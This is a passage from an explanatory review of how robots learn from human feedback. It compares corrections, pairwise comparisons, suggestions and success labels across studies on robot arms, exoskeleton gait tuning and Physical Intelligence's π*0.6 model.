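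People gave the corrections in three tests with a physical arm. In the first, the arm had to push a T-shaped object into a U-shaped one. From the ten hardest starting positions, CLIC succeeded eight times, a diffusion policy trained on the same data three times, and another imitation method once. In the second, the arm learned to catch a ball from separate corrections for the arm and the gripper. By the end it always caught the ball within two attempts, and 40% of the time on the first.

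In the third test, pouring marbles from a bottle into a bowl, the teacher needed different kinds of feedback at different stages. At first the teacher took over and supplied whole actions, because the untrained arm was wrong in so many ways. From the 16th rollout onwards, the teacher gave only directions, which were easier for small adjustments. Success rose from 60% at the 26th rollout to 90% by the 41st. CLIC learns nothing when the teacher stays silent, so the researchers suggest adding praise to reinforce good behaviour.

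### What people find easier

Celemin and colleagues cite three studies in which users preferred explaining how to do a task, or how to do it better, over rating how good an action was. But rating one action differs from choosing between two, so these studies do not show that people prefer corrections to comparisons.

Simple questions save time. *ProCompNav* (2026) describes a robot that must find a particular object after an ambiguous request. Twenty people took a median of 9.25 seconds to answer its questions in their own words and 2.69 seconds to choose between two answers, and all 20 preferred choosing. In a further test, 14 of 20 people preferred to receive the questions in a batch instead of at intervals. But these questions were about which object the person meant, and someone choosing between two rollouts also needs time to watch them.

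Precise controls can be more tiring to use than loose descriptions. In *PrioriTouch* (2025), a robot's arm rested against people's arms or abdomens, as it might during personal care. Ten of the 11 participants preferred describing the contact over setting its magnitude with controls, and they reported a significantly lower workload when describing it. The researchers consider this a reasonable trade of precision for ease. The participants were all aged 21 to 28 and had no mobility limitations, so people who need such care might answer differently.

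Free descriptions also vary in how much information they give the robot. In the ProCompNav study, 89% of the open-ended answers in Korean had three words or fewer. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), a study of assistive robots for people with paralysis, participants watched a whole task and commented on it phase by phase. Their comments averaged 73 words but ranged from 4 to 226.

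### Comparing gaits and suggesting changes

A person can also give both comparisons and corrections. Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019), in *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, let people do this while wearing Atalante, a motorised frame that moves the wearer's legs. The wearer does not have to work to walk, so their energy use is a poor measure of their comfort. Tucker and colleagues chose comparisons because earlier studies of internet search and autonomous driving had found them more reliable than numerical scores.

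After each short walk, the wearer said whether it was better or worse than the last one, since people had trouble remembering more than two. The wearer could also ask for longer, slightly longer, shorter or slightly shorter steps, and the program recorded each request as another comparison. Step lengths ranged from 8 to 18 centimetres, and "slightly longer" meant an increase of 10% of that range. If someone asked for slightly longer steps after a walk with 12-centimetre steps, the program recorded that 13 centimetres was better than 12. It could give these requests less weight than comparisons between gaits the person had tried.

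Three people without disabilities each tried 20 gaits. They then ranked three more without knowing the program's predictions, and all three rankings matched those predictions. In simulations, adding suggestions sped up learning in every version the researchers tried.

The first program could handle only one or two settings at a time. *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (Tucker, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) extended it to six, including step width, step duration and pelvic tilt. With ten values each, six settings give a million combinations, too many to evaluate after every answer. The new program evaluates only gaits on a random line through its current best guess and gaits the wearer has already judged or suggested.

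Six people, again without disabilities, each tried 30 gaits over about an hour. They then compared the program's final choice with four random gaits, without knowing that this test had begun. They preferred the program's choice in 20 of 24 comparisons. Four people preferred it every time, one preferred it three times out of four, and one only once. Beating random gaits is a fairly easy test, and nobody trained the exoskeleton with comparisons alone, so the benefit of suggestions for real wearers has not been measured.

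The wearers also disagreed about what makes a gait comfortable. A measure that favours keeping the body's weight steadily over the feet predicted all of one person's choices but only half of another's. A measure that favours more dynamic walking predicted 12.5% of the first person's choices and all of the second's. More recent work still uses preferences to adapt exoskeletons to their users. *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences* (2025) describes a system that adjusts the force at the hips while the person walks, and *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* (2026) continues this approach.

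*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) describes a study in which people taught a seven-jointed arm with two demonstrations, two corrections and two comparisons. A competing method received two demonstrations and four comparisons. Both had six interactions, but the effort involved may have differed, because guiding an arm through a task is usually harder than choosing between two motions.

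### A large robot model trained without comparisons

Physical Intelligence, a company with far more robots and data, used success labels and corrections instead of comparisons. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) describe a vision-language-action model that the company trained to make espresso, fold laundry and assemble boxes. Its initial training used tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. The robot then practised, and people labelled each rollout as a success or a failure. During some rollouts, an expert also watched and took control to correct mistakes.

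A second network learns from the labels to predict how many steps remain until the task is finished, with a large penalty for failure. These predictions give an advantage for each stretch of behaviour. If the network predicts 100 remaining steps and then predicts 80 ten steps later, the robot has come 20 steps closer to finishing in only 10 steps, so the advantage is 10. If the second prediction is 95, the advantage is −5.

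In *advantage conditioning*, the policy learns to imitate all the behaviour, good and bad, with the label "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" added to its input. When the robot is working, the program always supplies the positive label. Torne and colleagues' method is similar, but takes its scores from people's comparisons.

Practice more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour for espresso and varied laundry, and roughly halved the failures. The success rate was above 90% on every task except varied laundry. The robot made espresso for 13 hours without stopping. These tasks are much longer and more practical than most that researchers have taught with comparisons.

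Amin and colleagues found that even experts correct a robot inconsistently, that taking over disrupts the task, and that corrections do little to improve subtle qualities such as overall speed. They used corrections only to fix large mistakes and show the robot actions it would not have found, and left fine adjustments to practice. Even so, the program labels every correction as positive, which assumes that the expert is always right.

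Success labels alone were often enough. After two rounds of 300 rollouts each, the robot folded T-shirts and shorts about 50% faster without any corrections. Assembling boxes took more human work, with 600 unassisted rollouts and 360 with corrections in each of two rounds. The tests do not show how much of the improvement in box assembly came from the corrections. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) has since adapted the same method to humanoid robots in shops.

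A success label can also express a preference if everyone agrees on it in advance. In one test, a folded T-shirt counted as a success only if its collar was centred and faced up. After 1,200 practice rollouts, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. But such a label applies to every user, and 1,200 rollouts would be a lot for a household that wanted its shirts folded differently.

### When each kind of feedback fits

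People often cannot operate a robot well enough to demonstrate a fast motion, and guiding the robot by hand may be dangerous. Celemin and colleagues recommend simple directional advice for these cases, and also when the robot is too large or stiff to move by hand or the user has no equipment for demonstrations. With the ball-catching arm, for example, the teacher could see that the gripper had closed too late without being able to time it correctly themselves. If the motion is too fast for the teacher to give such advice, they can still compare recordings.

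Comparisons have the clearest advantage when no human can perform the task and nobody knows which action to change. Akrour and colleagues' original example was swarms. Corrections are still possible for some tasks that humans cannot perform, such as controlling the simulated arm with 50 joints.

Comparisons also suit matters of taste, such as comfort. Suggestions can speed up the search if the user understands the settings, which is partly why Tucker and colleagues chose their six gait settings. A wearer can ask for a shorter step but would probably struggle to ask for a different torque at the left knee.

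If safety matters during learning, comparisons are a poor choice on their own, since the person answers only after the robot has acted and may already have broken a plate. An intervention can prevent the accident, but somebody has to watch the robot and react in time. A team could use interventions until the robot is reliable enough to run safely, then switch to comparisons to adjust its style. That order would also spare people from comparing the uniformly bad rollouts of early training.
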